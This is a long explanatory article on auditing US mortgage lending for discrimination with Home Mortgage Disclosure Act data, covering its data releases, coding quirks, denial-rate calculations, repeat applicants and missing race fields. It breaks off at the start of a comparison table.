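# Auditing mortgage lending for fairness with Home Mortgage Disclosure Act data: data quality problems and their effects

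## What HMDA data record and what a fairness audit asks of them

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), a 1975 United States law, requires most mortgage lenders to report every application for a home loan. Each record includes the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, details of the loan and the property, and the lender's decision. Federal regulators publish the records each year after removing or coarsening some fields to protect applicants' privacy, and keep a fuller confidential file for themselves and some of their researchers. No public dataset on car loans or credit cards pairs the applicant's race with the lender's decision in this way, which is largely why fair lending research in the United States focuses so heavily on mortgages.

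A fairness audit of lending compares how lenders treat applicants from different groups and judges the result against a stated standard of fair treatment. HMDA data suit the comparison well because they cover refusals as well as loans, but they include only some of the facts about applicants needed to judge whether a refusal was fair.

### From neighborhood totals to single applications

Congress passed the Act in response to complaints about redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages across whole neighborhoods because of who lived there. Community groups in Chicago and other cities had argued that savings institutions took deposits from older urban neighborhoods and lent the money elsewhere. Congress agreed that some lenders had helped such areas decline by failing to offer adequate home finance to qualified applicants. The Act set no lending quotas but required depository institutions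 to disclose the mortgages they had granted in each census tract, a statistical area of a few thousand people, so that residents and officials could see where each institution was lending.

Totals of loans granted leave out applicants who did not get a loan, so they cannot show whether a tract has few mortgages because lenders turn applicants away or because few people apply. Congress amended the Act in 1989 to address this. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago wrote a few years later that the amendment required lenders to report the outcome of every application, along with the loan amount and the applicant's race or national origin and annual income. The amendment also added a purpose to the Act: helping regulators find possible discrimination and enforce the laws against it.

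Regulation C, the federal rule that implements the Act, determines which lenders report and what they report. Banks, savings institutions, credit unions and independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits, must report unless their yearly number of loans falls below the reporting threshold. The FFIEC (2026), the council of federal regulators that publishes the data, counted 4,782 reporting institutions for 2025. The list of fields has grown considerably since 1989, with the largest expansion in 2018.

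### How an application becomes a record

Suppose a nurse who earns $78,000 a year wants a $216,000 mortgage to buy a $240,000 house. She first phones a lender to ask about rates. HMDA data don't include this call, so if the loan officer discourages her and she gives up, she won't appear in the data.

She then applies. Regulation C defines an application as any request for a loan that follows the lender's own procedures, so the same request can count as an enquiry at one lender and an application at another. The form asks for her ethnicity, race and sex, which she may decline to give. If she declines when applying in person, the lender must fill them in based on her appearance or surname. Race recorded this way is called observed race.

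Next the lender verifies her income, obtains a credit score and orders a valuation of the house. The decision depends heavily on two ratios. Her debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by her monthly income, here $2,860 over $6,500, or 44%. The combined loan-to-value ratio (CLTV) is the sum of all loans secured by the property divided by its value, here 90%. Most lenders also run the application through an automated underwriting system (AUS), software such as Fannie Mae's that recommends whether to approve the loan. An employee called an underwriter usually makes the final decision.

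The lender records the result of an application in a field called "action taken": the loan was originated, approved but not accepted by the applicant, denied, withdrawn by the applicant, or closed by the lender because the file was incomplete. A sixth value marks a loan that the reporting institution bought from another lender. For a denial, the lender also gives one or more reasons, such as debt-to-income ratio or credit history.

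The lender enters all of this as one line, the HMDA record, in its loan application register (LAR), which it files once a year. Each record describes an application, not a person, so if the nurse had applied to three lenders, the data would hold three records with nothing to link them.

### Denial rate, raw gap and adjusted gap

The denial rate of a group is the number of its applications that lenders denied, divided by the number in a stated set of decided applications:

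r(g) = D(g) / N(g)

The words "stated set" matter, because the rate moves when an auditor counts or leaves out, for example, approvals that the applicant did not accept. The raw gap between groups A and B is the difference between their denial rates. It holds nothing else constant:

raw gap = r(A) − r(B)

According to Chicago Fed tabulations, the 1993 denial rate for conventional home-purchase loans was 34.0% for Black applicants and 15.3% for White applicants, a raw gap of 18.7 percentage points. For government-backed loans that year, the rates were 22.2% and 11.8%, a gap of 10.4 points. The raw gap thus depends heavily on which loans the auditor includes.

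The adjusted gap is what remains after the auditor holds recorded characteristics of applicants and loans constant. One way to compute it is to sort applications into classes s of similar cases, take the gap inside each class, and average the gaps with weights w(s) that add up to one:

adjusted gap = Σ w(s) × [r(A, s) − r(B, s)]

An invented lender with 100 decided applications from each group, sorted only by DTI, shows the difference between the two measures.

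| DTI of applicant | Group A: decided | Group A: denied | Group B: decided | Group B: denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% or less | 40 | 4 (10%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Above 43% | 60 | 18 (30%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| All | 100 | 22 (22%) | 100 | 9 (9%) |

The raw gap is 22% − 9% = 13 points. The gap within each DTI class is 5 points, so the adjusted gap is 5 points whatever weights are used. The other 8 points arise because group A has more applicants with high DTI, whom the lender denies more often.

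With many characteristics the classes become too small to compare, and auditors turn to regression. In the simplest version they fit

denied(i) = a + b × group(i) + c × x(i) + error(i)

where denied(i) is 1 if the lender denied application i and 0 if not, group(i) is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and x(i) stands for the recorded characteristics. The coefficient b is the adjusted gap. Many studies use a logit model instead, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, and then convert the result into a difference or a ratio of denial rates.

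An adjusted gap accounts only for the variables in x. Early HMDA records had no credit history, net worth or employment history, and the public file still lacks credit scores. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore took applications from the 1990 HMDA files for the Boston area and added details of each applicant's finances, credit history and personal characteristics. With these held constant, the denial rate for Black and Hispanic applicants was still about 1.6 times the rate for White applicants. Critics challenged both the reliability of the data and the model.

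Hunter and Walker, working with the Chicago Fed, answered some of that criticism by cleaning the Boston data and fitting a model in which race could matter more for some applicants than for others. Their sample had 1,726 approvals and 265 rejections. Among applicants with good credit histories, the model put the chance of approval at 96% for White applicants and 95% for Black and Hispanic applicants. Among those with at least one account 60 or more days past due, the figures were 90% and 82%, a gap of 8 points. A single adjusted gap would depend on the mix of applicants. It would be 1.7 points if nine in ten had good histories and 4.5 points if half did. An auditor who reports only the average can miss the applicants for whom race seems to count most. The 8-point gap also rests on few cases, because the model splits only 265 rejections by race, credit history and debt.

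### Auditing a lender, auditing the market, training an algorithm

An audit of one lender compares people who applied in the same period and so, in principle, under the same credit policy. A gap in outcomes between similar applicants is then hard to explain except by the lender's own conduct or a characteristic missing from the data. But a small lender may have denied only a handful of applicants from a given group in a year, too few to tell a pattern from chance.

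An audit of the whole market has a large sample but mixes lenders with different standards. Suppose a strict lender denies 30% of applicants from either group and a lenient one denies 10%. If three-quarters of group A apply to the strict lender and three-quarters of group B to the lenient one, the market's denial rates are 25% and 15%. The raw gap is 10 points, although neither lender has a gap. This is a real difference in access to credit, and it may result from where lenders open branches and advertise, but no underwriter at either lender treated the groups differently. Comparing applicants only within lenders removes this part of the gap, which suits an audit of underwriting but not one of access.

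Machine-learning researchers also use the records to train models that predict the action taken from the other fields. They then measure how the predictions differ between groups, or test a technique meant to reduce the difference. The results are findings about the model or the technique, not about any lender. A model that accurately reproduces past decisions will also reproduce any discrimination in them.

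It is unclear how often HMDA data have been used this way, despite their reputation. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from machine-learning conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021 and documented 226 datasets. Nine of these appeared in ten or more articles, and HMDA was not among them. The most used were Adult, an extract from a 1994 US population survey (118 articles), COMPAS, which holds criminal risk scores (81), and German Credit (35). The survey covered computer-science venues and selected articles by words in their titles, so it would have missed most of the work by economists, who have used HMDA data since the first loan-level releases. Its objections to the most used datasets included contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and age. It also noted that many articles used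 sex as the protected attribute in German Credit, although nobody can reliably recover it from that dataset. HMDA records, by contrast, come from real lending decisions, with a new file each year. Fairness researchers have also used them to test race proxies, which are estimates of race from a surname, an address or both. Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, generally bars lenders outside the mortgage market from asking an applicant's race, but mortgage records let researchers check the estimate against the applicant's own answer.

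### What US law counts as lending discrimination

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids it in all types of credit, including mortgages. ECOA originally covered only sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA.

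Lawyers distinguish two kinds of fair-lending violation. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that harms one group more than others and has no legitimate business justification, whether or not the lender intended the effect. From 1977, Regulation B recognized both, with the second called the "effects test".

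The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the effects test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. A neutral criterion now violates the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor people based on a protected characteristic. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, the only one of these provisions that applies to the nurse's first phone call. The ban now covers statements that the lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

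The dispute is over how to read ECOA. The CFPB pointed out that the statute lacks the wording about effects found in other civil rights laws, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that ECOA allows claims based on effects. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and briefing runs to January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer,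 2026), an announcement by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

Disparate-impact claims are still available in mortgage lending because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits them. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, issued a proposal in January on its own regulation for these claims, but a regulation cannot overturn the Court's reading of the statute. The Federal Trade Commission is among the federal agencies that have stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, which leaves enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact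 rule*.

The legal theory determines which characteristics an auditor holds constant. For the invented lender, a disparate-treatment audit compares applicants with similar DTI and examines the 5 points that remain. A disparate-impact challenge to the lender's DTI policy concerns the other 8 points, which adjusting for DTI removes. The lender could still defend the policy by showing that high DTI predicts default, but both sides would need repayment records, which HMDA does not collect.

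## Choosing a data release and deciding which records count

To compute a raw or adjusted gap, an auditor must first choose a file, because regulators publish a single year's records in five versions that differ mainly in how many of the lenders' later corrections they include. The auditor must then decide which records count as lending decisions, which can matter far more than the choice of file. In one invented set of 2,000 applications, the gap is 6, 11 or 17 points depending on which records are counted.

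### Five releases of one year's data

Lenders file their registers for a calendar year by March 1 of the following year, but they can correct them long after that. According to the FFIEC's *HMDA Data Collection Timelines*, they have until December 31, 2028 to resubmit their 2025 records.

The modified LAR comes out first and contains what each lender filed by the deadline, with the usual privacy changes. The 2025 version was out by about April 1, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *2025 HMDA Modified Loan Application Register Data Published* (2026). The CFPB reported in *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* that it covers about 4,768 lenders. Users can download one lender's file or a combined file for all of them. Buresch (2025), in *Understanding HMDA Data Releases*, a guide from the data vendor Polygon Research, notes that the modified LAR lacks two groups of fields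 that the CFPB adds later. One reduces each applicant's race and ethnicity answers to a single value, and the other describes the census tract, such as the minority share of its population.

The Snapshot, a fixed copy of all filings on one date, follows in early summer and includes those fields. The FFIEC's *Static Datasets* says that date is typically one month after the deadline, but it lists freeze dates of May 1 in 2023 and 2024, May 19 in 2025 and June 2 in 2026. Lenders therefore had a month longer to correct their 2025 records before the freeze than they had for their 2023 records.

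The other three releases include later corrections. The FFIEC updates the Dynamic file every week. It freezes the One-Year file at least 12 months after the deadline and the Three-Year file at least 34 months after it. The Three-Year file is the final release for each year of data.

| Release | When the FFIEC captures the records | Corrections by lenders | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified LAR | Around the March 1 deadline | Almost none | A first look at a lender in spring |
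| Snapshot | Two to three months after the deadline in recent years | The earliest | A study of the latest year |
| Dynamic | Every week | All to date | Checking whether a lender has refiled |
| One-Year | At least 12 months after the deadline | About a year's worth | A study of a year with no Three-Year file yet |
| Three-Year | At least 34 months after the deadline | All | A study of an older year |

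A repeatable study needs a file that doesn't change, so the Dynamic file is unsuitable unless the author archives a copy. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) uses the 2023 Snapshot to study Chicago for this reason and gives its freeze date. Where a Three-Year file exists, it is the better choice because it is just as fixed and includes the corrections. The FFIEC may regenerate a Snapshot after publication and give it a new date, so authors should state both the release and the freeze date and keep their own copy.

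The HMDA Data Browser, the FFIEC's online tool for filtering and downloading records, makes it easy to mix releases by accident. It uses the newest frozen file for each year, so the same query can return different records after an update. A user who downloads data for 2022 to 2025 in December 2026 gets Three-Year records for 2022, One-Year records for 2023 and 2024, and Snapshot records for 2025. Differences between those years may come partly from the extra time lenders had to correct the older records. Downloading the Snapshot for every year avoids most of this problem.

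The compliance vendor RiskExec compared the 2025 Snapshot with the earlier modified LAR in *Reading the Latest HMDA Peer Snapshot Data With Care* (June 2026). It found that record counts had changed for 44 lenders. It reported more than 215,000 affected records but did not make clear whether that is the size of the change or the total for those lenders. Another 12 lenders appeared only in the Snapshot. The code for the supervising agency differed for 81 lenders, which together had just under 500,000 records.

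RiskExec attributes most of the changed counts to lenders that refiled. It says the Snapshot takes the agency code from the cover sheet that each lender submits, while the modified LAR took it from a CFPB database that may be out of date.

The 2023 Snapshot had about 10 million rows, so changes on this scale would probably move a national denial rate very little. They could matter a great deal in an audit of one of the 44 lenders, or in a small market where a new filer does much of the lending. An audit that groups lenders by regulator would put 81 of them in different groups depending on which file it used. RiskExec's count leaves out lenders that changed the contents of their records but not how many they filed, for example by correcting the race on a hundred applications. RiskExec did not measure how any of the changes affected denial rates.

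### Codes for values that are missing or do not apply

Many HMDA fields that look numeric also contain text or code numbers that mean there is no value. "NA" means that the field does not apply, as with the interest rate on an application that the applicant withdrew before a decision (CFPB, *A Beginner's Guide to Accessing and Using Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Data*, 2022). "Exempt" means that the lender used its partial exemption, which was introduced in 2018 and lets smaller lenders omit most of the fields added that year. In fields that hold code numbers, lenders report the exemption as 1111, according to the FFIEC's *Public HMDA*, the official list of fields and values.

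"NA" and "Exempt" entries are not randomly distributed across the file. Denied applications have no interest rate, so deleting every row with a gap in any column deletes every denial. Rathod and colleagues left the interest rate out of their model for this reason. They turned "NA" and "Exempt" into blanks, then dropped the 3,957 rows (3.8% of their sample) that lacked any of the four financial values they needed. The overall denial rate changed from 23.9% to 23.5%. Comparing these rates is a sensible check, but an audit would need to repeat it for each racial group, since the gap between groups can change even when the overall rate is stable. Dropping "Exempt" rows also removes small banks and credit unions from the sample.

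The age fields use 8888 for an age that is not available and 9999 for a record with no co-applicant. The public file otherwise gives age in bands such as 25–34, and a script that converts the bands to midpoints may leave 8888 in the data as a number. If 99 applicants are 40 years old and the hundredth has the code 8888, their average age is calculated as about 128.

The same code can also mean different things in different fields. In the race fields, 3 is Black and 5 is White. In the ethnicity and sex fields, 3 means that the applicant did not provide the information in a mail, internet or telephone application, and 5 in a co-applicant field means that there is no co-applicant. The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) column mixes formats, with whole percentages from 36 to 49 and bands such as "20%-<30%" below and above that range.

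The official documents sometimes conflict. For example, the FFIEC's *Modified LAR Schema* allows 1111 as the first denial reason, but the *Public HMDA* list does not. It is safest to tabulate every value that occurs in a field before filtering on it.

### Derived race and ethnicity

A record has room for five race codes for the applicant and five for the first co-applicant, and the same again for ethnicity. The derived fields reduce each set of ten to one value. The CFPB's *Derived Fields Categorization 2018 Onward* (2020) lists the rules for race in this sequence:

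1. If the applicant's first race field is blank, the value is "Free Form Text Only". The applicant wrote in an answer, which the public file omits.
2. If that field holds the code for "not provided" or "not applicable", the value is "Race Not Available".
3. If the applicant gave one minority race, alone or together with White, and no co-applicant gave White, the value is that minority race.
4. If the applicant gave several minority races and no co-applicant gave White, the value is "2 or more minority races".
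5. If the applicant gave only White, and the co-applicant also gave only White, gave no race or does not exist, the value is "White".
6. If the applicant gave a minority race and the co-applicant gave White, or the applicant gave only White and the co-applicant gave a minority race, the value is "Joint".

Ethnicity follows the same pattern. The blank and unavailable cases come first. "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino" come next, and each applies only if the co-applicant did not give the opposite answer. "Joint" then covers applicants who gave opposite answers.

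The CFPB explicitly requires users to apply the steps in order only for a different derived field, on loan limits. For race the order seldom matters, because most of the rules exclude one another. An exception is an applicant who ticks both "Asian" and the more detailed "Japanese". Someone who counts these as two races would apply rule 4, but the CFPB first folds detailed codes into the broader group, so the value is "Asian". RATA Associates' *HMDA Peer Data for Peer2Peer using the Revised Race, Ethnicity and Sex*, a note from another compliance vendor, reports that the company's software classed such applicants as having two or more minority races until the CFPB released these rules in October 2020. Older analyses may therefore place a few Asian applicants in a different category.

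The rules give more weight to the person listed first on the form. If a Black applicant has a co-applicant who gave no race, the record counts as Black, but it counts as "Race Not Available" if the same two people apply with their names in the other order.

Comparisons between Black and White applicants also leave out mixed couples, whose records are labeled "Joint". In the Chicago sample of Rathod and colleagues, 2,219 of 103,481 records were "Joint". Their denial rate was 15.1%, compared with 20.9% for White applicants and 38.6% for Black applicants. Even if all the "Joint" records included a Black applicant, which is unlikely, adding them to the Black group would lower its denial rate only to 35.8%.

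Confusing race with ethnicity can distort an audit more. HMDA records the two separately, so the derived race value "White" includes Hispanic applicants who gave their race as White. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FFIEC Announces Release of 2023 HMDA Data Snapshot* (2024) gives the FFIEC's 2023 denial rates for one narrow class of home-purchase loans as 16.6% for Black applicants, 12.0% for Hispanic White applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic White applicants. The Black and non-Hispanic White rates differ by 10.8 percentage points. If one in five White applicants were Hispanic, an auditor who used only the derived race field would calculate a White denial rate of 7.0% and a gap of 9.6 points.

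An auditor can avoid these problems by using the original fields. The Urban Institute (2024), a research organization that publishes neighborhood indicators from HMDA data, builds its own categories from the answers of both applicant and co-applicant instead of using derived race. This takes more work but lets the auditor decide how to handle couples and state the rule.

### Which records are lending decisions

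The "action taken" field has six codes for applications and purchased loans and two for preapprovals, in which a lender commits to lend up to some amount before the buyer has chosen a house. Code 7 is a preapproval request that the lender denied, and code 8 is one that the lender approved but the applicant did not accept.

Purchased loans are the clearest case for exclusion. The institution that reports one did not decide on the borrower's application, and the lender that made the loan may have filed its own record of it. Every purchased loan was also approved, so counting it lowers the denial rate. If a lender denies 100 of 1,000 applications from White applicants, its denial rate for them is 10%. Including 250 loans to White borrowers that it bought lowers the rate to 8%, with no change in how it treats applicants. Race is also often missing on purchased loans.

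Approved applications that the applicant did not accept belong in an audit of underwriting, because the lender agreed to lend. Many researchers still drop them, which makes the lender look slightly stricter than it was.

Withdrawn and incomplete files are harder to classify. An applicant may withdraw because another lender offered a better rate, or because a loan officer hinted at a denial. A lender closes a file as incomplete when it does not receive the documents it asked for, which may be the applicant's doing or may reflect how much help the staff gave. Lenders can also give "Credit application incomplete" as a reason for denial, so one lender may record a denial where another would record an incomplete file.

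Lenders record a denied preapproval request under code 7, but a preapproval that leads to a loan appears among the originated loans, with a flag in a separate field. An auditor who adds code 7 to the denials therefore has to use that flag to find the matching approvals. Most studies drop codes 7 and 8. The CFPB's beginner's guide does the same in an exercise that counts home-purchase applications in Birmingham, Alabama, keeping only codes 1 to 5. That selection suits a count of applications but not a denial rate, because it includes applications that ended without a lender's decision.

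The next choice concerns the type of loan. Three types follow such different lending standards that pooling them with ordinary mortgages can produce a gap by itself:

- A reverse mortgage pays an older homeowner money against the house with no monthly repayments, so income matters less.
- An open-end line of credit lets a homeowner borrow and repay repeatedly, usually behind an existing mortgage.
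- A business-purpose loan may finance a rental property, and the lender may look mainly at the expected rent.

HMDA has a flag for each, with the values yes, no and 1111 for exempt. Keeping only records marked "no" discards every record for which a small lender used its exemption, while removing only those marked "yes" keeps the exempt records but may let in some credit lines. Lien status, which shows whether a loan is first in line for repayment if the house is sold, has no exempt value, so an auditor can keep the exempt records and restrict the sample to first liens. This removes most of the unidentified credit lines.

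The FFIEC bases its published denial rates on a much narrower set of records than most research uses, covering only conventional, first-lien, closed-end loans to buy an owner-occupied, site-built home for one to four families. Rathod and colleagues describe no filter on loan type or purpose. They started with 204,100 records for the Chicago area and kept only originated loans and denials, which removed 69,206 records, or a third. Their raw gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants in 2023 was 17.7 percentage points, compared with 10.8 in the FFIEC's national set. The two samples also cover different places and define White differently, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to loan type.

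The same issue affects their finding on applicants with similar finances. They used a clustering algorithm to group applicants by income, loan amount, DTI and CLTV. In one group, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White applicants. The financial measures alone cannot explain this gap, as the paper concludes, but product type might explain part of it. The group's average loan was $116,000 and its average CLTV only 42.7%, which suggests that it included many home-equity loans and credit lines. An auditor would want to check whether the gap persists within each product before attributing it to unequal treatment.

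### How the denominator changes the gap

Suppose a market has 1,000 applications from White applicants and 1,000 from Black applicants, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Originated | 700 | 520 |
| Approved but not accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Denied | 100 | 160 |
| Withdrawn | 130 | 180 |
| Closed as incomplete | 50 | 120 |

Each of the following denial rates is a defensible summary of those figures.

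| Calculation | White | Black | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied ÷ all records | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 160/1,000 = 16.0% | 6.0 points |
| Denied ÷ (originated + approved but not accepted + denied) | 100/820 = 12.2% | 160/700 = 22.9% | 10.7 points |
| Denied ÷ (originated + denied) | 100/800 = 12.5% | 160/680 = 23.5% | 11.0 points |
| (Denied + incomplete) ÷ (originated + approved but not accepted + denied + incomplete) | 150/870 = 17.2% | 280/820 = 34.1% | 16.9 points |

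The first calculation gives the smallest gap because 300 of the Black applications but only 180 of the White ones ended without a decision. Those files count in the denominator of the denial rate but not in the numerator, so they lower the rate more for Black applicants. The last calculation counts every incomplete file as a denial. This surely overstates denials, but it shows how large the gap could be if lenders used incompleteness to turn people away. Approvals that applicants did not accept are too few to matter much here.

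The second calculation is the natural choice for an audit of underwriting because it includes every application the lender decided and no others. The version with incomplete files is also useful, because a large difference between the two gaps, as there is here, gives the auditor a reason to examine how the lender handles unfinished applications. That examination requires more than HMDA data, which do not include what the lender asked for or whether it reminded the applicant.

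### One person, several records

These rates describe applications, not people. Roughly 22% of applicants in the United States apply for more than one mortgage, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *What About the Close Calls*. Some want to compare offers, and others apply again after a refusal. The public file does not link their records and omits the loan identifier that lenders report.

Repeat applications can create a gap in denial rates between groups that lenders treat alike. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for mortgages and lenders deny 20 people in each. All 20 in group A apply to another lender, which denies 10 of them, while nobody in group B reapplies. Group A's denial rate is then 25% (30 of 120 applications), and group B's is 20% (20 of 100). Yet 90 people in group A were approved, compared with 80 in group B.

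Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin (2025), in *Precision Without Labels*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, developed a two-step method for finding such applicants without using their names. From the confidential file for 2018 to 2023, they kept the 65.5 million first-lien applications that lenders had approved or denied.

First, they sorted the applications into cells, so that all applications in a cell matched exactly on nine characteristics: census tract, property type, occupancy, loan purpose, loan type, the applicant's race, sex and age, and whether there was a co-applicant. Then, within each cell, they grouped applications that were close in date, income, loan amount, credit score and loan-to-value ratio. No two applications in a group could be further apart than a set tolerance. A tight tolerance gives few false matches but misses many true ones. They tried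 96 combinations of tolerance and distance measure before choosing one.

No list of true matches exists against which to check the result, so they relied on the fact that a person can take out only one first mortgage on a property. If a group contains two originated loans, it must have joined two different people. Let m be the share of groups with two originated loans and p the share of applications that end in a loan. Two unrelated applications both end in loans with probability p², which gives a ceiling on the share of false groups:

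share of false groups ≤ m / p²

Suppose a method produces 1,000 pairs of applications, and 80% of applications become loans (p = 80%). About 64% of false pairs would then contain two loans. If 80 pairs contain two loans, there are about 125 false pairs in total, and the method is right in 87.5% of cases. The researcher can also delete the 80 pairs known to be wrong, which leaves 45 false pairs among 920 and raises the accuracy to 95.1%.

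For HMDA the authors estimated a precision of 92.3%, meaning that about 92 in 100 groups of applications really do come from one person. *Constructing Applicants from Loan-Level Data* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, estimated 93%. The estimate assumes that one borrower's decision to take a loan is independent of another's. If false pairs came mostly from types of application that seldom end in a loan, fewer of them would contain two loans, and the true precision would be lower than estimated.

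Precision does not measure how many repeat applicants the method misses, and the method probably misses most of them. The researchers kept only pairs, dropping larger groups, and ended with 314,344 pairs, about 1% of the applications. They acknowledge that these are likely a small and perhaps unrepresentative fraction of all repeat applicants. Because loan type must be identical, the method cannot match the applications of a person who is refused a conventional loan and then applies for a government-backed one. The resulting sample of people who applied twice is useful for studying how lenders treat the same applicant, but the method cannot reduce the file to one record per person.

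An outside auditor cannot easily group repeat applications from the same person, because the public file lacks application dates and credit scores. In simulated data, about 95% of groups were correct when the date was available, but only 64% were correct at the same tolerance without it. Searching for exact duplicates would not solve the problem, since people change their applications between attempts. Applicants whose first application failed tended to report a slightly higher income and request a slightly smaller loan the second time.

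This problem affects an audit of a single lender less, because most repeat applications go to other lenders. An auditor who studies the whole market with only the public file should describe the denial rate as a share of applications and avoid any claim about the share of people who could not get a loan.

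## Why race and ethnicity are missing, and how often

Auditors need to sort applicants by race, but many HMDA records don't give it. Published figures for missing race in recent data run from about 6% to 23%, mostly because authors counted different things. Rates also differ between lenders for other reasons. At one of the largest lenders, hundreds of loan officers were not asking applicants their race.

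### What lenders must ask and record

Regulation C requires lenders to ask every applicant for race, ethnicity and sex, but what they do after a refusal depends on how the person applied. If the applicant refuses in person, the lender must record race based on observation. According to the CFPB's chart *Collection and Reporting of HMDA Information about Ethnicity and Race*, the lender must use the broad categories, so it can enter "Asian" but not "Korean", and since 2018 it has also had to flag the entry as observed.

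If an applicant declines to give their race or ethnicity online, by mail or by phone, the lender does not have to guess and reports that the applicant did not provide the information. An institution that buys a loan may leave out the borrower's race, even if the original lender recorded it.

The public file has no field that separates applications made in person from those made by telephone or online, as the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a fair-lending advocacy group, pointed out in its report on the 2020 data (NCRC, 2022). An outsider who finds "not provided" on a record therefore can't tell whether the applicant declined to answer on a website, as the rules allow, or a loan officer broke the rules by not asking. Any applicant can opt out, and the lender's duty to fill the gap covers only applications made in person. *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans*, an article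 in Fortune (del Castillo, 2024), misstates these rules by saying that applicants must give the information in person and by telephone but can opt out online.

### The rise of missing race in the 1990s

The first systematic account was *Missing Race Data in HMDA* by Dietrich (2001), an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It tracked records for owner-occupied homes from 1993 to 1999. For each type of loan, the table gives the share of records missing race and the part of that share that lenders attributed to mail or telephone applications. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures some mortgages and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees others. Conventional loans have neither kind of backing.

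| Loan type | Without race, 1993 | Without race, 1999 | Remote applications without race, 1993 | Remote applications without race, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, home purchase | 11.4% | 19.1% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Conventional, home improvement | 16.9% | 31.9% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Conventional, refinancing | 12.0% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 30.2% |
| FHA, home purchase | 21.7% | 23.2% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
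| FHA, refinancing | 25.7% | 29.4% | 8.3% | 16.2% |
| VA, home purchase | 22.5% | 27.2% | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| VA, refinancing | 24.5% | 35.2% | 7.6% | 15.4% |

Remote applications account for most of the rise in missing race data in conventional lending. The share of refinancing records without race grew by 26.8 percentage points, and remote applications accounted for 24.2 of those points. For home purchase loans, they accounted for 6.2 of 7.7 points. Lenders began taking applications over the internet in late 1996, and First Union, a bank that pursued online lending aggressively, was missing race on nearly 90% of its 1999 applications.

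Two of Dietrich's choices make his missing-race rates look high by today's conventions. He counted the race code "Other" as missing, although applicants could choose it themselves, and he included purchased loans. His later comparisons exclude purchased loans, and based on the counts he gives there, 11.6% of conventional home-purchase applications were missing race in 1999, rather than 19.1%. For refinancing, the rate falls only from 38.8% to 33.9%.

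Dietrich offered four explanations besides remote applications and purchased loans. When applicants declined in person to give their race, some loan officers marked the field "not applicable" instead of entering the race they observed. Mortgage brokers, who handled about half of all originations and had no duties under HMDA, did not always pass the information on, and the rules were vague about whether the lender then had to obtain it. Data-entry errors were another possibility, but the share of records with detected errors fell from about 4% in 1990 to under 0.5% in 1993, so errors can hardly explain the rise in missing data over the following six years. Finally, lenders might leave out race to hide discrimination. Dietrich thought such fraud was rare but had no way to measure it.

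The trend continued after his data ended. Wyly and Holloway (2003), in *American Housing Dilemmas*, put the share of records without race or sex at about 8% in 1993 and 30% in 2001. In 2000, the file included about 4.7 million single-family loan applicants whose race was unknown. Wyly and Holloway used applications filed in New York City between 1998 and 2001 to test two explanations, that consumers had grown tired of giving out personal data and that lenders had changed how they found and served customers. Lender type and reporting rules explained missing race better than applicant characteristics did.

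This evidence is statistical and comes from one city, without interviews of applicants or loan officers. Still, consumer attitudes would have had to change enormously in less than a decade to explain the rise, while the move from branches to call centers and websites was obvious. The rules also played a part, because until January 2003 lenders did not have to ask people who applied by telephone for their race or ethnicity. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Agencies Coast as Loans with Missing Race Data Increase* (2001) reported that senior officials in at least two banking agencies were responding slowly to the early studies or ignoring their own experts' warnings.

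### Why published shares differ

Several organizations have published figures for the years since 2018. The CFPB released an analysis in June 2024. NCRC followed its report on 2020 with *The Critical Need to Address Missing Data in HMDA*, on the 2021 data, and del Castillo reported figures for 2023. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a figure for seven years of home-purchase applications. The most recent figures are the 2024 loan counts in the notes on method of *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, by NCRC's head of research, Richardson (2026).

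| Source | Year of data | Records in the denominator | Missing race |
|---|---|---|---|
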